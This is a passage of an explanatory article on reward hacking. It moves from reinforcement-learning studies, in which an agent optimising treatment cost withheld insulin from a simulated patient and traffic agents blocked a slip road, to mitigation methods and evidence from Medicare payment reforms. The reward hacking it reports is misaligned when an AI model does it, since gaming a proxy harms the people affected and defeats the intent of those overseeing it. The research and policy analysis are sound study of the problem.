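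Something similar probably happened with the insulin. A conventional controller gives the most insulin when glucose is high, so treatment tends to cost least when the patient is healthy. Withholding insulin keeps the cost low at all times, so low cost no longer indicates good health. In another of the paper's tests, the proxy was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars raised it by stopping on a motorway slip road and blocking everyone behind them. Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five tests.

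The definition is lenient. The hospital with $11,000 to cut would not count as reward hacking if it cut $8,000, even though it would lose most of the possible gain.

### Who decides what the true objective is

Pan and colleagues (2022), who first used this simulated patient to study reward hacking, also examined a case with the objectives reversed. Their agent optimised the patient's health, while they assumed that the patient cared about cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. When they used a larger, more capable model, its treatment was more expensive and therefore worse by the patient's assumed standard.

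The two experiments use much the same patient, but an agent fails for putting health before money in one and for doing the reverse in the other. The simulator cannot be used to determine which priority is right, because the researchers chose the "true" objective in each case. Neither choice is absurd. Someone who pays for his own insulin may well accept slightly worse glucose control to pay the rent, but he would be unlikely to accept the treatment that produced a score of 599,000.

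At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, more than three months' supply for someone on 40 units a day. An agent that had to pay for emergencies would therefore have the same financial incentive to prevent them as a hospital has to prevent readmissions.

An objective based on health still requires a choice of how to measure it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that SimGlucose offers several measures related to the patient's health, and that combining them sensibly is hard without knowing what the clinician intends. They used a single measure.

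### A penalty for leaving existing practice

In the invented hospital, plan B does harm by making a rare situation common. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into a repair, called occupancy-measure regularisation. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. The repair works in four steps:

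1. Run the reference policy and record the situations and actions that occur.
2. Run the agent and do the same.
3. Measure how far the two records differ.
4. Subtract a penalty for the difference from the agent's cost score, train the agent a little on the result, and repeat.

The measure of difference is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (new share − old share)² / old share.

χ² divides by the old share, so moving patients into a rare situation raises it much more than moving them into a common one. Plans A and B each move nine patients in every hundred, but χ² is about 0.10 for plan A and about 0.82 for plan B.

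The agent then maximises

proxy score − λ√χ², where λ = σ(proxy) × √(1 − r²).

Both plans raise the savings score by 0.3 standard deviations. When r is 0.78, the penalty is 0.20 for plan A and 0.56 for plan B, so plan A still looks worthwhile but plan B looks worse than changing nothing. If the proxy were perfect (r = 1), the penalty would be zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective limits the harm. If the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

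gain in the true objective ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²],

with each gain in standard deviations under existing practice. When the bracket is positive, the true objective must have improved, even if nobody has measured it. For plan A the guaranteed gain is 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.29.

A patient's glucose can take too many paths to count, so the researchers train a second neural network to predict whether a given moment came from the agent or from the reference policy. They use its predictions to estimate how unusual the agent's behaviour is. The table compares versions of the penalty, each at its best strength.

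| What the agent optimised | Health-risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (reference policy) | 72,600 |
| Cost alone | 599,000 |
| Cost, with a penalty on unusual actions | 74,800 |
| Cost, with a penalty on unusual situations | 54,700 |
| Cost, with a penalty on unusual situations and actions together | 47,600 |
| Health alone | 43,400 |

The best version was still trained on cost, but it achieved about 86% of the improvement achieved by the agent trained on health. A penalty on actions alone prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. Giving slightly less insulin than usual can look harmless at each step, yet over many steps it can let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Developers commonly use an action penalty when they train chatbots on human ratings. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent there, because a chatbot's situation consists only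 of the prompt and the words it has already produced.

These results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried seven strengths for the best version, and the agent beat the reference policy with only three of them. It scored 164,000 with the weakest penalty and 113,300 with the strongest. The latter score is odd, since a heavy penalty should keep the agent close to the reference policy. Errors in estimating the penalty may explain it. Liu and colleagues also object that the researchers picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do if the true reward were unknown.

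### Preparing for the worst true objective

Many different true objectives could have the same correlation with cost. Liu and colleagues therefore imagine an opponent who, for any policy the agent considers, chooses the one on which that policy does worst. The agent then searches for the policy whose worst case is best, which is why they call the method max-min.

The opponent's choice has an exact formula, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. If P is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, the worst possible change in the true objective is

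r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

This comes to +0.18 for plan A, so plan A helps patients under every true objective the opponent could choose. It comes to −0.29 for plan B, which is the harm plan B does in the example.

On the simulated patient, max-min did about as well as the occupancy penalty. The reference policy in these experiments had a health-risk score of 79,700, so the figures do not match those in the table. The occupancy penalty reduced this score to 49,700 and max-min reduced it to 48,200. Max-min also improved the cost score by 44% compared with the reference policy. Although the agent trained only on cost, it also made treatment about 40% less risky, because max-min kept it near existing practice.

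Max-min's advantage is in the worst case, where it scored −1.7, compared with −27.5 for the original occupancy penalty, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero. Much of that difference came from training the second network more thoroughly, which alone improved the occupancy penalty's worst case to −8.8. The extra training increased the total time for the insulin task from about 7 hours to 37. All three worst-case scores are below zero, so none of these policies was guaranteed to beat existing practice, although all of them did in the simulator.

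Someone also has to specify r, and a poor choice can do harm. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine assumed values, from 0.1 to 0.9. With every value from 0.1 to 0.6, the patient ended up worse off than under the reference policy, and at 0.1 his health-risk score was 169,300. They chose 0.9 because it had the best worst case, which they could determine without looking at the patient's health. The agent trained with 0.8 would have been considerably better for him, with a score of 33,300.

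The researchers attribute the general pattern to a low r making training too conservative, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Copying the reference policy has a worst case of zero, so a perfectly trained agent would never have a worst case below that, yet the agent with an assumed r of 0.1 had a worst case of −318. Training evidently failed to find the best policy by its own standard, possibly because the second network misses rare situations, a weakness the researchers suspect in the insulin task.

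A better way to choose r is to measure it. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of cases, calculating its correlation with the proxy, and using the low end of the confidence interval to be cautious. A hospital could do this by following up a random sample of patients to find out how they were coping at home. It would then need some of the outcome data that a cost target lets it do without, but from far fewer patients.

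### Correcting the score from comparisons

Instead of holding the agent back, a designer can try to fix what it is told to optimise. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty score and learn a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired score = proxy + g.

At first g is zero. The agent trains on the current score, and a judge then compares examples of its treatment with examples from the reference policy and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network adjusts g to fit these judgements, the agent trains again on the repaired score, and the cycle repeats. The method allows for mistakes by the judge. If one course of treatment is d points better, the judge prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 88% when d is 2.

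A single judgement leaves a lot open. Suppose that the judge prefers a conventional week of treatment to a cheap week in which glucose ran high, but the proxy ranks the cheap week first. The correction could raise the score of the conventional week or lower that of the cheap one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards the second option by minimising

misfit to the judgements + λ₁ × (average g² in pairs that the proxy ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² for the better treatment in pairs that it ranked wrongly).

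The λ₁ term keeps the score unchanged where it already agrees with the judge. The λ₂ term discourages changes to the better treatment's score, so most of the correction is made to the worse treatment's score. Both terms shrink over successive rounds, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

This design suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. The insulin task was a hard test of it because a cost score also penalises good treatment for using insulin. The repaired score still led to better health than the reference policy did. It also beat the alternatives, which included learning a new score from scratch and penalising departures from the reference policy. The reference policy did not need to be good, because the judge only needs something different to compare the agent with. Performance was largely unchanged when the researchers replaced it with a random policy.

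In these experiments, a formula with access to the true reward judged which treatment in each pair was better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough judgements from human experts would have been too expensive. Each treatment consisted of as many as 5,760 dosing decisions, and a doctor would find it hard to compare two such records. In a simpler task, where a robot waters tomatoes, they made the formula less reliable, and the agent performed worse. A comparison that the formula used to get right 90% of the time now came out right only 75% of the time.

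Once the agent's policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, assuming that the judge never makes a mistake and compares every possible pair of treatments from the two policies.

### Stopping early

A repaired score can still fail if an agent optimises it for long enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired scores for well beyond the usual number of steps. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the patient's health eventually deteriorated. The researchers recommend training a new agent for only as many steps as were used while repairing the score.

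This is a form of early stopping, which means ending the optimisation before the proxy and the true objective diverge. It would suit the hospital with $11,000 to cut, but the managers would need something other than the accounts to judge when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) found that optimising an imperfect proxy often lowers the true reward after a certain point, and derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. The rule can be applied without knowing the true objective, but it requires a limit on how far that objective can differ from the proxy. If the limit is set too high, training stops while the true reward could still be improved.

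### The faults of existing practice

The occupancy penalty and max-min both treat unfamiliar behaviour as dangerous. That is sensible when existing practice is good, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal reference policy leads to a nearly optimal result as long as the guaranteed gain isn't negative. But they also describe cases in which a better policy exists and the guaranteed gain can never exceed zero. If improvement requires something the reference policy never does, the method cannot guarantee that improvement. For example, a hospital that has never offered physiotherapy at home would have no record of it, and an agent that had to stay close to the hospital's past practice would be unlikely to suggest it.

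Existing practice in health care is also a worse model for an agent to follow than a carefully tuned insulin controller. Under fee-for-service, it includes much unnecessary treatment, and a strong penalty for departing from it would preserve some of that along with the useful care. If doctors have been undertreating some group of patients, an agent that stays close to their habits will do the same. Corrections from a judge can avoid this, because the judge may prefer the agent's treatment to the conventional one, but only if the judge notices which patients are being undertreated.

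The simulation leaves out much of what a hospital can do in response to a cost target. The agent controls one man's insulin and nothing else, so it can harm him only through poor treatment. It cannot turn him away in favour of a healthier patient, add a diagnosis to his record, or send him home for his family to look after.

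## Randomised trials of paying one price per episode

Hospitals can do all of those things, and from 2016 to 2024 Medicare gave hundreds of them a reason to try. In its Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement model (CJR), CMS picked metropolitan areas at random and made most hospitals there responsible for the whole cost of a hip or knee replacement and the recovery after it. Hospitals elsewhere stayed under the old rules. Participation was mandatory at first, so a later difference between the two sets of areas is much more likely to come from the payment rule than from the kind of hospital that volunteers for such schemes. The evidence from Baptist was weaker because it lacked this protection against self-selection.

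### The price, the window and the bonus

An episode ran from admission until 90 days after the patient left hospital. It included nearly everything Medicare paid for, from the operation to nursing facilities, home visits and readmissions. Surgeons and facilities still billed Medicare for each service. Once a year, in a step called reconciliation, CMS compared each hospital's spending with a target price. A hospital that had spent less could receive the difference as a bonus, and from 2017 a hospital that had spent more had to pay money back.

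CMS based the target price on past spending and took 3% off as Medicare's share of the savings (Markovitz, Lahiri and colleagues, 2025, *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model*). If past episodes averaged $25,000, the target price would be $24,250, and a hospital that cut its average to $22,750 would beat the target by $1,500. In the first year it could keep only about $1,210 of that, because CMS capped bonuses at 5% of the target price. The caps on bonuses and penalties were both due to reach 20% by the fifth year.

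To receive any of the savings, a hospital also needed at least 5 points out of 20 on a quality score, and a higher score entitled it to a larger share. The score drew on the rate of complications after hip and knee replacement and on patients' ratings of their experience. Neither measure shows whether a patient can walk without pain. In the first year CMS calculated the score almost entirely from data that predated CJR, so hospitals could do little to change it.

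CMS did not count patients who died during the episode, so an early death could not make a hospital's costs look lower. Frail patients had less protection because CMS at first adjusted the target price only for the billing category of the operation and for hip fractures. This gave hospitals a reason to turn away people with other serious illnesses.

### The first two years

CMS divided 196 eligible areas into eight groups by population and past spending, then randomly selected 75 for CJR and left 121 as controls. Areas with high past spending had a better chance of selection. CMS later dropped eight of the 75, largely because many of their hospitals had joined another bundled-payment scheme. It did not drop similar areas from the control group, which could have biased the comparison.

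Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues (2019), in *Two-year evaluation of mandatory bundled payments for joint replacement*, dealt with the problem by counting all 75 areas as treated. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*, also started from the original draw. Being drawn raised an area's chance of ending up in CJR by 89 percentage points rather than 100, so they scaled up the differences they found to compensate.

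Barnett and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The share of patients discharged from hospital to a post-acute facility, such as a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital, fell from 42.2% to 31.6% in CJR areas, but it also fell from 41.3% to 33.1% in control areas. With a simple before-and-after study, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop in CJR areas to CJR.

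The table shows the estimated effects of CJR. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data, and "points" means percentage points.

| Outcome | First year (Finkelstein and colleagues) | First two years (Barnett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending per episode, before bonuses | –$453 (–$909 to $3) | –$1,084 (–$1,409 to –$760) |
| Discharged to a post-acute facility | –2.9 points (–4.95 to –0.90) | –2.5 points (–3.0 to –2.1) |
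| Complications | –0.002 points (–0.21 to 0.21) | –0.04 points (–0.2 to 0.2) |
| Readmissions within 90 days | 0.01 points (–0.55 to 0.58) | –0.6 points (–0.9 to –0.2) |
| Deaths within 90 days | – | –0.06 points (–0.2 to 0.1) |
| How sick the patients were | –0.01 conditions per patient (–0.07 to 0.05) | –0.1 points in the share at high risk of large bills (–0.5 to 0.4) |

Hospitals saved money almost entirely on post-acute care. The share of patients discharged to facilities fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share who went home with visits from a home-care agency rose by the same amount. Patients who did go to a facility stayed 1.7 fewer days. Spending on the hospital stay itself hardly changed.

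Medicare kept little of this money. Of the $1,084 saved per episode in the first two years, it paid hospitals $872 in bonuses and kept $212, or 0.7% of the cost of an episode. In the first year, bonuses may have exceeded the savings. With bonuses included, Medicare spent $234 more per episode in CJR areas, though the interval ran from $214 less to $683 more. A third analysis put the two-year reduction at $582 per episode before bonuses, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing facilities. The official evaluators estimated a net saving of $17.4 million over the two years, but Healthcare Dive reports that their range ran from a loss of $41.2 million to a saving of nearly $76 million.

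One result suggested that hospitals might be choosing their patients. The share of joint-replacement patients who had originally qualified for Medicare through disability fell by 0.6 percentage points more in CJR areas than elsewhere (interval 0.2 to 1.0), a relative drop of about 4%. This was one of many secondary comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if it was real, it explains hardly any of the savings, because adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics reduced the estimate by only 2.5%.

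### When half the areas could leave

Baptist's costs fell by 21% under bundled payment, whereas the trials found a reduction of 2% to 4%. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Volunteers may already have expected low costs, or may have been unusually good at cutting them. The financial incentives in CJR's first year were also about a quarter as large as those in the earlier voluntary programme.

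CMS then provided a direct test of who volunteers. In 2018 it made participation optional in 33 of the 67 areas, those with lower past spending. Of the 310 hospitals there, 75 stayed. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, found that two kinds of hospital were more likely to stay:

- Hospitals that could raise their revenue without changing anything. If a hospital's episodes already cost $22,000 and its target price is $24,000, it can collect bonuses for carrying on as usual. Einav and colleagues call this "selection on levels".
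- Hospitals that had changed their behaviour a lot while participation was compulsory, presumably because they found it easier to cut costs. This is "selection on slopes".

Selection on slopes keeps the hospitals that respond best, but selection on levels keeps hospitals that gain financially without changing care, which costs Medicare money. Einav and colleagues estimate that the voluntary programme gave hospitals inefficient transfers and reduced social welfare compared with the status quo. They also found that other feasible designs could have avoided much of the waste.

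*10 years after CMS' first mandatory bundled payment model*, in Becker's Spine Review, reports that Medicare lost money overall on CJR's first five years, largely because of the volunteer hospitals. Large payouts during the pandemic also contributed. From October 2021, CMS removed the volunteers, based target prices on more recent spending and adjusted them for patients' age, poverty and recorded illnesses. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025) estimates that Medicare saved $112.7 million from then to the end of 2023. Over that period, hospitals cut spending by about $975 per episode, and their readmissions, emergency visits, deaths and complications changed much as they did at control hospitals.

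Becker's quotes a critic who complains that CJR did not improve outcomes, access or equity. That is a fair objection to a programme meant to improve care, but unchanged outcomes are reassuring for anyone worried that a cost target will damage care.

### Patients outside the programme

CJR covered only patients in traditional Medicare. Many older Americans get their Medicare cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage, and hospitals earned no CJR bonus for sending these patients home sooner. Yet in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects*, Finkelstein and her co-authors found that CJR affected the care of Medicare Advantage patients about as much as that of the patients it targeted. Kim and Jacobson (2024), in *Outcomes by Race and Ethnicity Following a Medicare Bundled Payment Program*, found related evidence in California, where discharges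 home rose more among Hispanic than white patients with Medicare Advantage.

This probably happened because surgeons and discharge nurses changed their habits for all patients, regardless of insurer. If so, the total savings were larger than Medicare's accounts show. Any harm would have spread in the same way, and a study that used a hospital's privately insured patients as its control group would have missed both the savings and the harm.

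New habits may also spread between hospitals. In a preliminary analysis of New York State, Zeng estimates that conventional comparisons understate CJR's effects by 40–50% because the effects spill over through networks of doctors. The state had only two CJR areas, so the figure may not hold nationally.

### How patients were coping at home

The official evaluators also surveyed patients to learn what billing records leave out. Abt Associates (2022), a research firm, compared answers from 8,433 CJR patients and 9,014 control patients. After the 90-day episode, CJR patients on average functioned no worse and were no less satisfied. They were slightly more likely to depend on caregivers, as one would expect if hospitals had passed some of the work to families.

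A later survey did not repeat that finding. Markovitz, Simon and colleagues (2024), in the previous year's edition of the official evaluation, found that patients whose surgery was planned reported similar satisfaction, amounts of help at home and improvements in function at CJR and control hospitals.

Patients with hip fractures at CJR hospitals reported a smaller decline in their ability to use stairs, and a smaller increase in their dependence on a walking aid, than those at control hospitals. They were also more satisfied and more likely to agree that they had left hospital at the right time. These patients might have been the first to suffer, because they are usually frailer and a hospital has little time to prepare them for surgery. CJR hospitals had not cut total spending on them, although they sent fewer of them to rehabilitation hospitals. The patients' reports are encouraging, but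 those who had died or were too ill to fill in a questionnaire could not report a bad result.

The results were worse for poor patients. Relative to better-off patients in the same group of hospitals, people who had both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes, reported worse function and more need for help at CJR hospitals than at control hospitals. Emergency visits also rose among the disadvantaged groups the evaluators examined, and spending on these groups fell further than spending on other patients. This pattern is plausible because a shorter facility stay is presumably harder on someone with nobody at home to help.

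Other findings were more favourable. Deaths fell among Black patients, who were also more satisfied with how CJR hospitals managed their care. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment System for Hip and Knee Joint Replacement*, had earlier found fewer readmissions among Black patients under CJR. There is also little sign that hospitals turned poor patients away. Operations on people with both kinds of insurance rose by an estimated 7.6% relative to control areas, though that could be chance, and operations on Hispanic patients rose by 11.1%. With so many subgroups and outcomes, some differences in either direction will be due to chance, but the result for poor patients' function is the clearest warning in the official surveys.

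Hospitals with many poor patients also did worse financially. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) found that they cut spending by about as much as other hospitals, but had to make deeper cuts to earn a bonus and received one less often. In 2023, 27 of the 32 hospitals that owed Medicare the most per episode were such "safety-net" hospitals. Staff told the evaluators that some patients lacked safe housing, transport or a relative who could look after them.

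### Why so little went wrong

The main reason is probably that hospitals had a lot of waste to remove. Discharges to facilities fell by about a fifth in the control areas and a quarter in the CJR areas, and complications fell in both. Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors often cannot tell who benefits from post-acute care or how much of it they need. Hospitals could therefore cut a large expense by sending patients home when they were well enough.

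Joint replacement is also easy to plan. By the sixth year, 88% of episodes followed planned operations. Hospitals ran classes for patients before surgery, started physiotherapy early and looked for high-risk patients whose health they could improve before the operation. They told the evaluators that they had more control over planned cases. The savings were consistent with this, at about $1,172 per planned episode and none for fractures.

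The 90-day window made hospitals financially responsible for many of their mistakes, but it protected patients less than it appears to. Barnett and colleagues' figures for 2015 imply that Medicare spent roughly $15,600 for each patient sent to a facility and about the same for each patient readmitted. A hospital that sent a patient home and then had to readmit her would therefore save nothing. But if going home raised her chance of readmission by 20 percentage points, the expected cost would be only about $3,100, much less than the saving from avoiding the facility. That saving is probably smaller for a patient who only just needs a facility, because her stay would be cheaper than average. Even so, the price of a readmission can hardly explain by itself why readmissions did not rise. Staff must also have been fairly good at judging who could go home, or unwilling to take the risk with those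 who could not.

Finally, the incentive was moderate. In the first year, a hospital earned nothing for cutting costs further once it had beaten its target price by 5%. In the invented hospital with $3,000 of waste and $8,000 of useful care to cut, a cap of that size would have stopped the managers while they were still removing waste.

### Harm that could have gone unnoticed

CJR changed where only about 25 in every 1,000 patients went after surgery, so averages across all patients would dilute any harm to them. If one of those 25 died as a result, the overall death rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, which is just inside Barnett and colleagues' confidence interval. With around 100,000 episodes a year in the areas that CMS selected, that would be about 100 extra deaths annually. The same interval also includes 200 fewer deaths a year, so this is not evidence that CJR killed anyone,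 but one of the largest payment trials ever run could have missed 100 extra deaths a year.

Harm that appears late is even harder to find. Half of the patients in the sixth-year survey had returned their questionnaires by about four months after leaving hospital (37 days after the 90-day period ended), which is too early to show whether a new joint will last. Because CMS chose the areas by lottery, researchers could still compare how many patients in each group needed a second operation within ten years. Finkelstein and colleagues, reporting early results, also could not yet study whether patients were taking more prescription painkillers, which the bundle did not cover.

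The surveys record how much help patients needed at home, but not what giving it cost their relatives.

It is hard to predict how hospitals would behave under more financial pressure. The later years provide some evidence: about 60% of hospitals owed Medicare money in 2023, and outcomes in billing records had still not worsened. But the target price for the simplest operations had fallen from $24,287 in the first year to $20,794, partly because more patients were having surgery without staying overnight. By then CMS based the price on a recent year's regional spending, so hospitals that cut their costs together lowered their own future targets. A hospital that already sends home every patient who can safely go would have to find other savings to meet a lower target.

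## Natural experiments with payment rules and owners

CJR's lottery was unusual, because Medicare generally changes its payment rules for the whole country at once. Changes of owner are not random either, since investors choose which hospitals to buy. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a change affected some patients or hospitals more than others for reasons that had little to do with their health or performance. The conclusions are less secure than those from a lottery, but the changes were often bigger, and hospitals had longer to adapt to them.

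### A fixed price for every stay

The fixed price that Medicare introduced in 1983 covers only the hospital stay. A hospital that sends a pneumonia patient home after six days instead of nine saves the cost of three days and still receives the full price. Unlike a CJR hospital, it isn't responsible for the cost of any nursing facility care the patient may then need. If the patient is readmitted a week later, Medicare generally pays for a second stay.

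The rule covered the whole country, so a team from RAND, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles had to compare patients treated before it with patients treated after it. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises the project. The team collected detailed data on 16,758 Medicare patients with heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a broken hip or a stroke at 300 hospitals in five states. Half of the patients were treated in 1981–82 and half in 1985–86. The team adjusted the results for how sick the patients were on arrival.

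*Comparing Outcomes of Care* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) reports that hospital stays became 24% shorter and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. That drop exaggerates the improvement, because patients who leave sooner have less time to die in hospital. Counting all deaths within a fixed period after admission avoids this problem. Mortality measured this way fell by 1.1 percentage points at 30 days and hardly changed at 180 days (29.6% before and 29.0% after).

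Treatment on the wards improved. In *Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (1990), doctors read the records of 1,366 of these patients and rated the care poor or very poor for 25% of patients in the earlier years and 12% in the later ones. The ratings seem to reflect real differences in care, since 30% of patients whose care was rated very poor died within 30 days, compared with 17% of those whose care was rated very good.

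One measure got worse. The share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition, for instance with a fever or new confusion, rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%. The number of unstable patients who went home instead of to another facility rose by 43%, so families probably took on more of the nursing.

Of the patients who left hospital in an unstable condition, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of those who left in a stable condition. Yet the share of patients leaving unstable could rise while overall mortality fell. That share rose by three percentage points, so even if instability caused the whole 6-point difference in deaths, the rise would have added only 0.18 deaths per hundred patients. Better treatment on the ward could easily prevent more deaths than that. The true number of added deaths was probably smaller, because patients who leave unstable tend to be sicker in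 the first place. A payer that tracked only mortality would have missed the rise in unstable discharges.

### What the fixed price caused

The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that hospital care was already improving. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) tried to separate the payment rule's effect from this trend by using time series and comparing groups of hospitals and patients. They concluded that the fixed price had not affected mortality, and that treatment had begun to improve before 1983 and continued to do so. But they attributed the rise in patients who went home in unstable condition to the fixed price.

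The finding on mortality still depends on an assumption about how fast care would have improved under the old rules. Cutler (1993), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments*, had a better comparison, because the new prices gave some hospitals less money per patient than before and others more. At the hospitals that got less, more of the deaths happened in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference in mortality had disappeared one or two years later. Apparently some patients who would have died within a couple of years anyway died sooner, which would not show up in data on two-year survival alone.

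Cutler also found more readmissions after the change, but attributed the increase to hospitals' accounting, since patients did not seem to be getting sicker. A hospital that splits one course of treatment into two stays can collect two payments. Readmission rates did not change for the five conditions the RAND team studied.

Some of the apparent saving in hospital days came from moving patients. In *Did Medicare's Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall?*, Newhouse and Byrne (1988) counted all Medicare patients, whereas earlier calculations had covered only ordinary acute hospitals. They found that the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984 because stays of more than 60 days increased markedly, though by 1985 the average had fallen below its 1981 level. The data were consistent with a shift of long-stay patients to hospitals and units that Medicare had exempted from the fixed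 price. In *Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System*, Neu and Harrison (1988) similarly concluded that care after discharge was replacing the last few days in hospital.

Moving a patient to a nursing facility does not necessarily harm her, and it is usually cheaper than keeping her in a hospital ward. But Medicare was paying for both, so the shorter hospital stays saved it less than they appeared to.

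Rehabilitation hospitals were among those Medicare at first exempted from fixed prices. Medicare later moved them to fixed prices too, and *Does How Much and How You Pay Matter?* (2008) found that no longer paying them for each extra cost lowered their costs by 7–11%. The new system had little or no effect on deaths or on the share of patients who returned to living in the community. Rehabilitation exists to help patients make that return, so the result is favourable, and it suggests that these hospitals had been providing some care that made little difference.

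### A penalty for patients who come back

A hospital paid a fixed price per admission has little financial reason to prevent readmissions, and may even gain from them. In 2010 Congress tried to correct this with the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which penalises hospitals when too many of their patients are readmitted to any hospital within 30 days of discharge. The programme began with heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia, and CMS imposed the first penalties in October 2012. Readmissions are expensive and can be a sign of poor care, so reducing them seemed likely to lower costs and improve quality.

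Gupta (2020) sets out the formula in the appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*:

penalty rate = sum over conditions of [max(0, r − 1) × payments for the condition] / all payments.

Here r is the hospital's readmission rate divided by the rate that CMS expects for similar patients. Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $100 million a year for inpatient care, $5 million of it for heart failure, and heart-failure readmissions are 10% above the expected rate. The penalty rate is 0.1 × 5 / 100, or 0.5%. CMS applies this rate to all the hospital's inpatient payments, so the hospital loses $500,000. A hospital below the expected rate gains nothing by going lower. CMS measures readmissions over three years and applies the penalty two years later, so a hospital that improves benefits only later.

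In the first round, CMS penalised 2,241 of the 3,128 hospitals it assessed and capped the penalty at 1% of payments, according to *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021). The cap later rose to 3%. Hospital profit margins average about 4%, so the largest penalties can be serious.

The readmission formula doesn't count deaths. A patient who dies at home a week after discharge can't be readmitted, so her death slightly improves the hospital's score. Medicare separately rewarded hospitals for keeping patients alive, but the readmission penalty could be 10 to 15 times as large as that reward. Michigan Medicine's *Death vs Readmission* describes research in which 16% of hospitals did well under the penalty although their patients were more likely than average to die in the month after leaving.

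### Did more patients die?

Two large studies in 2018 used Medicare records to answer this question and reached opposite conclusions. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They divided the decade into four 30-month periods, two before the programme was announced, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They weighted the patients so that each period had a similar mix, and compared the share who died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

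Among heart-failure patients, this share rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 after the announcement and 0.52 after the penalties began. Among pneumonia patients it rose by 0.04, then 0.26, then 0.44. Both increases were significantly faster than before the programme. Among heart-attack patients, deaths fell after the announcement and did not change significantly when the penalties began. One of the researchers, Changyu Shen, said that if the programme was responsible, it may have caused about 10,000 deaths in five years (IDSE, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Associated With Higher Mortality*, 2018).

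Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, fitted a line to monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014. The line could bend in April 2010, just after the announcement, and again in October 2012. If the programme had increased deaths, the line for deaths after discharge should have bent upwards. It did not bend significantly for any of the three conditions, while the line for readmissions bent sharply downwards in 2010. Deaths after discharge were rising for heart failure and pneumonia, but they had been rising since 2007 for heart failure and 2006 for pneumonia, well before the law.

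A third study, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019), projected the trend in deaths from 2007 to early 2010 forward and measured how far actual deaths departed from it, separately for Black and White patients. The researchers had expected Black patients to suffer more, because the hospitals that treat them are more likely to incur penalties.

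For each of the three studies, the table shows by how many percentage points the death rate within 30 days of discharge exceeded the rate predicted by the earlier trend after penalties began. The first column is the sum of the two excess increases that Wadhera and colleagues reported, and the second is calculated from Khera and colleagues' slopes.

| Condition | Wadhera and colleagues | Khera and colleagues | Huckfeldt and colleagues |
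|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.47 | about +0.2 | +0.67 (White), +0.30 (Black) |
| Pneumonia | +0.62 | about –0.2 | +0.05 (White), –0.48 (Black) |
| Heart attack | –0.29 | about –0.1 | +0.13 (White), –1.52 (Black) |

For heart failure, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All the estimates are positive, and the dispute is partly about whether the rise could be due to chance. Khera and colleagues estimated that the announcement steepened the monthly rise by 0.006 points, with a confidence interval from –0.002 to 0.015. An effect at the top of that interval would produce about the 0.22-point excess that Wadhera and colleagues found over their 30-month periods. Khera and colleagues are right that they found no evidence of an effect, but their data do not rule one out.

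### Trends, baselines and sicker patients

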